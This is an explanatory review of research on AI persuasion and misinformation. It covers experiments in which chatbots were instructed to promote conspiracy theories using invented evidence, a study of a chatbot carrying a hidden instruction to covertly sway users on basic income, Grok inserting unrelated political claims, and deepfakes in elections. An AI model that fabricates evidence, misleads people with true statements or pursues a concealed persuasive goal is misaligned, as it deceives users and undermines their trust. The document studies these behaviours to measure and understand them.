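Someone could use true facts about the Nepal flood to suggest that officials were hiding its cause. They could list the US Geological Survey's change of explanation, the conflicting reports of where the avalanche began, and the months that passed before the government declared the missing dead. They would have to leave out the satellite images and the slow work of collecting names, which explain all three.

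People used the technique long before chatbots. Slate Star Codex repeats an example from the journalist Tim Harford, in which tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

Fact-checkers who test sentences one at a time will miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To catch it, they have to identify what the argument omits, which requires knowing the subject and not just looking up claims.

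Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each study with the most accurate claims. In these, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies, close to the overall averages. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so these results do not establish that lying adds nothing. Some theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, involve many odd but genuine facts, so a model can argue for them with fewer invented claims.

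### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth study repeated the test with 1,272 people and four of the most advanced models at the time. The models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows every model that usually followed the instruction to promote a theory.

| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
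|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to lie | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to lie | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, free to lie | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

All three newer models in the table shifted people's beliefs further than GPT-4o had, in both directions, and wrote about twice as many words per conversation. Two of them persuaded better with falsehood and the third with truth, so greater persuasive power did not consistently favour either.

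The number of lies does not explain how persuasive these models were. Gemini made more than twice as many false claims as Claude, yet it raised belief less. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also followed the instruction less often. Still, the result does not suggest that lying as much as possible makes a model more persuasive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.0 points on average. A developer can therefore build a capable model that favours the truth in this kind of test. But a propagandist can choose a different model, and the other three needed no special tampering to promote the theory.

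Participants in the fourth study also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for a theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8, 8.5 and about 4 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

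Arguing against a theory changed the posts about three times as much as arguing for one, even when Costello and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If they behave the same way on real platforms, a person misled by a chatbot will often not pass the falsehood on to friends. The posts were hypothetical, though, so writing one put nobody's reputation at risk.

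### Persuasion by quantity of facts

Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues, such as housing, immigration or taxation. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Most of these positions are neither true nor false, so the experiment tested whether false evidence persuades better, not whether false conclusions do.

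The researchers randomly assigned one of eight instructions to each conversation. These included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and providing facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that general instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

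Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these results to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per claim. The instructions differed in other ways too, so this correlation does not prove that adding one more claim to a conversation would add 0.3 points. But the same pattern appeared across different models and training methods, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

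Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When instructed to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The number of accurate claims still roughly doubled, from fewer than 8 to more than 15, so the lower accuracy rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model persuaded people by lying. A model pressed for more facts may run out of those it can state reliably and make more errors.

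Another language model with web search judged the accuracy of the claims, as in the studies by Costello and colleagues. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but a high correlation does not rule out scores that are too strict or too lenient overall. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, while Costello and colleagues counted one as false if it scored below 40. Comparisons within each project are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

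A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. An initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4, which is still notable for a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in daily life. They also tested models from early 2025, which were well behind those in Costello and colleagues' fourth study.

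### Two tests of the selection argument

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the selection argument directly. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent only the one with the largest predicted effect.

With freely available models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked the chatbot to lie. With the leading companies' own models, persuasion rose by only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, so choosing among them brings little benefit.

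In a separate test, the researchers told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was an estimated 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to provide facts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of giving a lot of information than a cause of persuasion.

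The test has a serious weakness, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If each claim adds 0.3 points, the effect of half a claim would be too small to detect. The result shows that telling this model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, but it is weak evidence of what a determined and skilful liar could achieve.

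In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the ban on lying cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the model became much less persuasive. Lying seemed to matter there and not in the British experiment partly because accuracy changed more.

The supply of true arguments is probably another factor. People arguing about higher taxes can cite hundreds of accurate figures, about hospitals and schools on one side and wages and investment on the other, so inventing more adds little. Someone who claims that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control the population has few supporting facts and would have to invent most of the case. Lying should therefore help most with claims that have the least evidence, which include most outright falsehoods. An experiment could test this by measuring how much true evidence exists for each claim and then randomly permitting or forbidding lies. Neither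 project did this.

The two findings are consistent but have different implications. On contested policies, a campaign has little reason to make a chatbot lie, and the chatbot's errors come mostly from making many claims quickly. On conspiracy theories, a developer who successfully forbids lying removes only part of the chatbot's persuasive power, because it can still mislead people with true statements, which is known as paltering.

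### Questions with a right answer

Quiz questions can directly measure whether people end up right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option questions. A persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

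People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less in both directions, to 78.0% and 62.4%.

Claude's false arguments thus lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, while its true arguments raised it by only 12.2. But the true arguments had fewer answers to change, since just 29.8% were wrong to begin with. They corrected a net 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8), while the false arguments spoiled 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). The true arguments did better by this measure, but some of that advantage may have little to do with the quality of the arguments, because people who get an answer wrong are often guessing and may be easy to persuade.

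In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded how confident people were before they talked with an AI model. The questions were mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic, on which people did no better than chance. The model, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, then argued for an answer. When it disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% of the time if its answer was false.

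Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. It was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Confident people were much harder to persuade than less confident people when their answer was right, but only slightly harder when it was wrong. This suggests that knowledge protects people more than certainty does, since people who know why an answer is right can counter a false argument.

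The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues showed some participants only the advisor's answer, with no reasons, and true answers did no better than false ones (25% against 32%). When participants received no feedback on their answers but could discuss them with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. This gives Alexander some support, because people could question the model's arguments only when it gave them. However, the gap was small on the first question and grew over later ones.

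A false position can also be hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to find the day when it reaches half its day 10 size, which is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up and admitted the error in 54% of conversations. Across all four experiments, the models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one only once in 1,467 conversations.

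GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, although Jones and colleagues had already removed the puzzles that caused the most trouble. If newer models follow instructions more strictly, truth may lose one of its advantages over falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The gap was much wider for human persuaders, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

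People seem to have trouble persuading others of falsehoods partly because they know they are deceiving someone. When human persuaders had to argue against the answer they had chosen earlier, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they could argue for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. The difference between human persuaders and GPT-5 was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that having a machine do the lying removes this obstacle.

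### Whether people learn to distrust a misleading chatbot

A persuader who misleads people can lose their trust over time, which a single conversation cannot show. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice with each question, by about 1.6 percentage points, while their willingness to follow its correct advice barely changed. The drop was sharper after a question on which a participant had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments. Participants' trust in human persuaders did not fall in this way.

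Jones and colleagues found that this kind of learning can fail when people don't see the right answers. In their third experiment, the model argued for the truth on all of the first four questions with some people and for a falsehood on all four with others. It then tried to talk everyone out of a correct answer they were confident about. Among people shown the right answer after each earlier question, the model succeeded with 67% of those it had always advised correctly and 21% of those it had always misled. Among people not shown the answers, it succeeded with 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

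The choice of questions may explain why the two experiments had different results. Liu and colleagues included general knowledge questions, where people sometimes know the answer and can recognize a false claim. They could rarely do this with the physics puzzles. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear, or may never show clearly whether the advice was to blame.

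## Exposure and effects outside the laboratory

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to read an article or talk to a chatbot, so nearly everyone assigned a message received it. In ordinary life, most people never see most messages, and a false article that nobody reads changes no beliefs, even if it was cheap to produce and would have persuaded readers.

### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the streams

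Music streaming services can measure the gap between supply and exposure because they can count both the tracks they receive and the tracks people play. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, with no real listener. If 85% of these streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

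AI music probably gets few plays because uploads consist of new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of songs that people already know. A new song by an unknown human singer would also get few plays. Poor quality is unlikely to be the main reason. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test of three songs.

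Deezer also limits exposure to the AI tracks it detects by removing them from automatic recommendations and leaving them out of its playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) credits such measures for AI tracks' low share of streams. The company has an interest in that explanation because it licenses its detection software to others. Its figures also do not separate the effect of its measures from that of listeners' habits.

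A social media platform would find it harder to do the same with false news. Software can learn to recognise the output of popular music generators, but false sentences have no comparable pattern that marks them as false. The platform would have to pay for fact-checking, or favour sources with a good record and accept that some accurate newcomers would lose readers.

### Exposure, persuasion and persistence

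The average effect of a message on a population is roughly a product of three numbers:

effect = exposure × persuasion × persistence

Exposure is the share of people who receive the message. Persuasion is the average change among those who receive it, and persistence is the fraction of that change that remains when it matters, for example on election day.

Suppose a fake video reaches 10% of a country's 4 million voters. Of those who see it, 2% switch from one candidate to the other, and half of these switch back before the election. The share of voters who end up switching is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 4,000 people. Each one takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other, so the margin changes by 8,000 votes. If the forger makes 1,000 more videos that nobody watches, the margin stays the same. If a television station shows the original to another 400,000 voters, the effect doubles.

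The product can overstate the effect when the people who see a message are not the ones it could persuade. Strong partisans consume a large part of all misinformation. If 80% of the video's viewers already opposed its target, the video could not switch their votes, and the estimate falls from 4,000 voters to 800.

### The case that the fears are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are exaggerated because exposure is limited. Its central point is that demand limits consumption, but it also compares countries. People can find conspiracy theories online almost anywhere, yet the theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that something other than supply determines how many people believe them. Demand is also easy to satisfy, because people who look for misinformation care more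 about the broad story than about any particular version of it.

Simon and colleagues were also sceptical that better fakes would matter much. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother to make their work look professional, perhaps because a polished picture can seem less authentic than a rough one. Fact-checkers struggled more with genuine pictures presented in a false context than with deepfakes. A model can write misinformation tailored to one person, but delivering it still depends on advertising systems and social media feeds, and the cost of reaching people remains.

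The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came to a similar conclusion in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, arguing that generative AI gives deceivers "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because distributing disinformation had always been harder than making it. They also warned that the focus on disinformation drew attention away from more urgent harms, such as nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes. Low average exposure does not make these images harmless, because one can hurt its subject even if only a few classmates see it.

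The argument depends on conditions that can change. Simon and colleagues attribute the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, but the number of fact-checking projects has since fallen. A low average can also hide a small group with very high exposure. An average of one false item per person per month could mean that everyone sees one, or that 1% of people see 100 each and the rest see none. The second pattern would barely change the results of a national survey but could lead a few people to harass an official or refuse treatment.

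### Conversation, coordinated accounts and better models

*Misinformation reloaded?* set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. That possibility deserves more weight now, because conversation persuades people more than a written message does, and the company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy the attention of users who open the program themselves. In a comment under Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, one reader similarly argued that a system that can keep interacting with each recipient is a new capability, not just a cheaper version of an old one. This argument is weaker on personalisation, which added little to persuasion in the large British experiment.

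Cheap automated accounts could also overcome the problem of distribution. Many feeds favour posts that attract likes and replies, so an operator with thousands of AI-run accounts could promote its own posts and make a fringe opinion look popular. Deezer's fraudulent streams show how far automated activity can inflate a count without reaching anyone. Platforms can respond, as Deezer does by paying no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated. Researchers judging such a campaign need to know how many real people it reached, and views and likes are a poor guide to that.

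Models have also improved greatly since 2023, and recent ones change people's beliefs more in conversation than GPT-4o did. But better models make messages more persuasive without necessarily bringing them to more people, and they can make true messages more persuasive too. The argument from limited attention therefore still applies to articles and videos that have to compete for an audience, though less clearly to an assistant that millions of people already consult and whose owner wants to influence them.

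### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden goal

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a less conspicuous attempt could achieve. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited.

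Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

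The hidden instruction was to watch for talk about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose the subject to give persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm opinions about basic income and it relates to everyday concerns.

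Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People the chatbot was meant to persuade in favor of basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people it was meant to persuade against the policy.

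The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. Three survey questions measure attitudes, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The vote is hypothetical, and support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
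| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is only narrowly statistically significant. It passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had preregistered, which can detect movement only in the intended direction, but the ordinary two-sided confidence interval just includes zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no clear growth over time.

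The interval for the covert remarks' effect on attitudes extends to 0.069 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a large effect from this treatment is unlikely. The experiment is much less informative about whether such remarks could change the result of a close election, because the interval for the hypothetical vote extends to 3.7 percentage points, and many elections are decided by smaller margins.

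### Why the covert effect was ten times smaller

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation with an argument for the assigned side. Velez and colleagues estimate that those who received such an argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the 0.36 for people in the open conversation.

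The rest of the difference comes from weaker messages and probably from fading. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. The complete calculation is then

0.36 × 0.39 × 0.49 × 0.50 ≈ 0.034

where 0.39 is the strength of a passing remark compared with an open conversation (0.14/0.36), 0.49 is what remained by the final survey (0.068/0.14), and 0.50 is exposure. These figures are only rough. The researchers defined the 24-hour group after the experiment, and its members selected themselves by what they talked about.

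More frequent remarks might not have persuaded participants more. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but the first group was no more persuaded. Both averages are low, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of 20 or 50 such conversations.

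The service's two models could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, single conversations with them about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. During the first four weeks of the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media was good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and nine weeks after the pilot ended it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one factual belief faded more slowly, and eight weeks after the first survey, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

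Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the operator, because people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They didn't use it any less during the eight weeks, but they had a financial reason to keep going.

The experiment may also understate what a company could do for other reasons. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues point out, however, that outsiders could detect a broad slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. They cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small. Since a preference for basic income is neither true nor false,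 the experiment measures how widely a hidden message spreads and how much it persuades, not whether falsehood has an advantage.

People rarely raise politics with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. These percentages count conversations, so the share of people who ever bring up the election could be higher. Someone who has 50 conversations a month and mentions the election in one of every 200 will bring it up about three times a year.

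### A recording two days before an election

The best-known case of a deepfake that may have influenced an election comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording appeared during the legal ban on campaigning just before the vote, which made it harder to answer. Progressive Slovakia came second with 18.0% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party Smer with 22.9%.

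The margin was about five percentage points, so the recording could have decided which party came first only if about 2.5% of all voters switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it. If one voter in ten heard it, a quarter of those listeners would have had to switch. That is a larger effect than an open conversation with a chatbot had on opinions about basic income, a subject on which few people had firm views. If half of all voters heard it, only one listener in 20 would have had to switch. There is no reliable figure for how many voters heard the recording, so nobody can tell which calculation is closer to the truth. In either case, Progressive Slovakia could have lost some votes because of it.

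Exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but that is not evidence of a late swing. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had persuaded would already have reported their new choice. The error must have come from something else, such as who agreed to answer.

Counts of known fakes from the 2024 elections suggest that AI fakes were a small part of the misinformation problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute reviewed 78 cases and found that half were not deceptive. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. But both figures cover only items that somebody noticed, and they leave out most of what people send in private messages. They also count items rather than viewers, although one fake that reaches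 a million people can matter more than many that reach nobody.

### Real and supposed deepfakes in Sudan

Most of the research on exposure comes from rich democracies at peace. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) covers Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces of General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, since April 2023. Few Sudanese trust the media, and most of the war's disinformation consists of false text or genuine pictures in a false context. AI fakes were still rare when Mohamed wrote, but some reached large audiences. In March 2024 members of the public used AI to make a recording in which Hemedti seemed to conspire with civilian politicians. Others later shared it as genuine, even though people had already identified it as AI-generated, and national television broadcast it.

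Mohamed analysed about 100 of the most-liked comments under each of two posts on X. The first post, from March 2024, contained an AI-generated recording in which al-Burhan seemed to plan an attack on civilians. People rejected the post in 82.1% of the comments and accepted it in 9.4%. Only 10.3% of the reasons they gave for rejecting it were about AI or fakery, while 37% were about distrust of the person who posted it. In another 16.4% of the reasons, people accepted the recording as real but disputed the caption, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings it mentioned.

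The second post came from Mubarak Ardol, a politician who claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was an AI fake. Investigators found that the recording was authentic. People accepted his claim in 1.9% of the comments and rejected it in 91.4%, most often arguing that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker when applied to the generators of 2026.

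People were more doubtful of genuine videos of Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated, or as showing a twin or a robot. When the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour, 52.6% of the 378 who had since seen a video of him believed it was real, while the others distrusted it or were unsure. A third of the people who answered a related question said the news of his death had made them happy. Mohamed concludes that people's wishes and loyalties influenced their judgements more than any skill at detecting fakes did.

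The evidence from comments is limited because people who comment on political posts are not typical of those who read them, and the most-liked comments may not represent the rest. Mohamed's category of distrust also included distrust of either the recording or the story told about it, so the 82.1% includes people who thought the fake was real. Most importantly, nobody knows what the commenters believed before they saw the posts. The study therefore shows which reasons people give in public for accepting or rejecting a recording, but not how much the recording changed their minds.

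### Paid exposure in the American midterms

Political advertisers can buy the exposure that other producers of AI content lack. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The multiple is so large because spending for the whole 2024 campaign was only about $62,000 ($187 million divided by 3,000).

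The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted the campaign ads that used AI. Its report *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 in May, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), also from the project, reported at least 164 by 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the total in mid-October at 220. The researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss ads in which the use of AI is neither disclosed nor visible.

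By mid-October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 promoting each ad. A generator can produce a short video for a tiny fraction of that, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the expensive part. Most of the $187 million therefore went to airtime and placement, which the sponsors might have bought for conventional ads instead.

An AI-generated ad can contain true information. According to PolitiFact, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in March with fabricated footage of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, reading out posts he had written on X. A viewer could learn something true about his opinions from the ad and still falsely remember hearing him say it. In May, 48% of the ads on the Wesleyan list carried a disclaimer about AI, but Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made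 ads* that by October more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. Some of this change may reflect how the researchers found the ads, because those with a disclaimer are the easiest to find.

None of these figures measures an effect on voters, but earlier research gives some reason to expect a small one. Velez and colleagues describe their covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations as comparable to the effect of ordinary campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity. In the 2020 experiment on Elizabeth Warren, a deepfake harmed her reputation no more than a conventional attack ad did.

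### What could reveal an effect on an election

Researchers cannot tell from an election result how much fakes affected it, because nobody can observe the same election without them. The party that bought most of the AI ads may have won because of the economy, or may have lost by less than it would have without the ads. Comparing voters who saw a fake with voters who did not is also unreliable, because people who follow partisan accounts see more fakes and already held different opinions.

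Random assignment solves this problem. A campaign could randomly divide districts or households into three groups and show one group an AI-generated ad, another the same script with actors, and the third no ad. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of using AI, and the difference between the second and third would be the effect of the message. Public records in the United States show whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to measure candidate choice through surveys or district vote totals.

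Researchers cannot ethically spread a malicious deepfake before a real election, but they could randomise how a platform responds to one. A platform that had decided to label a fake or recommend it less could start with a random half of its users, and researchers could then compare what the two halves believed. If no platform cooperates, researchers can use a survey that was already under way when a fake appeared, and compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. This evidence is weaker because it assumes that nothing else changed opinions in those days, which is rarely true at the end of a campaign.

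Small effects also require very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in the share of people who vote for a candidate, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where p is the candidate's share of the vote. If p is 50% and everyone in the treated group sees a fake that changes the share by one percentage point, each group needs about 39,200 people. If only one person in ten sees it, the average change in the treated group falls to a tenth of a point, and each group needs about 3.9 million. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison.

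## What fakes do to trust in genuine recordings and news

A fake that fools nobody can still do harm, because people who learn that convincing fakes exist may become less willing to believe genuine recordings. Whether that doubt is justified depends on how strong recordings are as evidence, and on how much weaker that evidence becomes when fakes are easy to make.

### What a video adds to belief

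A recording is evidence of an event because it is likelier to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Suppose a rumour says that a minister took a bribe in a hotel lobby, and a voter gives it a 10% chance of being true. If the minister did take the bribe, there is a 50% chance that somebody filmed it and published the video. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing fake would appear. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the bribe once a video has appeared:

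P(bribe | video) = P(video | bribe) × P(bribe) / [P(video | bribe) × P(bribe) + P(video | no bribe) × P(no bribe)]

= (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.0509 ≈ 0.98

The video raises the voter's belief from 10% to 98%. If a fake would appear 5% of the time instead, the belief rises only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%, even though the video may be genuine in both cases.

The 5% is the chance that someone would fake this particular event, not the share of fakes among all videos. A forger has a motive to invent a bribe but hardly any to invent a delayed train, so millions of synthetic clips need not make a video of the delay less credible. If a second, independent witness published a video and the same probabilities applied, belief would rise from 53% to 92%. But a forger who can make one video can usually make another from a different angle, so a second video adds very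 little unless its source is independent.

Weak evidence also leaves people further apart than strong evidence does. Another voter might start out thinking the rumour had a 50% chance of being true, 40 points higher than the first voter's estimate. When fakes are rare, seeing the video makes this voter 99.8% sure and the first 98% sure, so they nearly agree. When a fake would appear 5% of the time, they end up 91% and 53% sure, almost as far apart as they began.

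Voters have to estimate the chance that a recording or news report is fake, and their estimate can be too high or too low. Someone who assumes 5% when the true figure is 0.1% will doubt good evidence, and someone who assumes 0.1% when it is 5% will be far too sure. A fall in trust may therefore be a sensible adjustment or an error, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey that measures only the fall.

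### Less information, or no check on liars

People have limited time and need some sources they can rely on without much checking. For events they could not attend, video is often the next best thing to being there, as the philosopher Don Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing*. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trusted video partly because faking it took so much time and money. Fallis argues that once faking becomes quicker and cheaper, videos carry less information than they did.

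Fallis builds on work by another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the event's probability. One way to measure the change is to divide the new probability by the old one and take the base-2 logarithm. The video of the bribe carries 3.3 bits when fakes are rare and 2.4 bits when a fake would appear 5% of the time. By this measure the video keeps almost three quarters of its information, although the voter goes from being nearly certain of the bribe to thinking it only slightly more likely than not.

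*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but argues that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible. Consistent with this, doubling the chance of a fake from 0.1% to 0.2% would lower the voter's belief after seeing the video only from 98% to 97%. The disagreement is thus partly about how likely a convincing fake is for a given kind of event, which philosophical argument alone cannot establish.

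Fakes may also deprive people of knowledge even when their beliefs are still true. *Real Fakes* discusses how fakes can undermine warrant, which is roughly what makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. A person who believes every flood video in a feed full of fakes will be right about the genuine ones, but only by luck.

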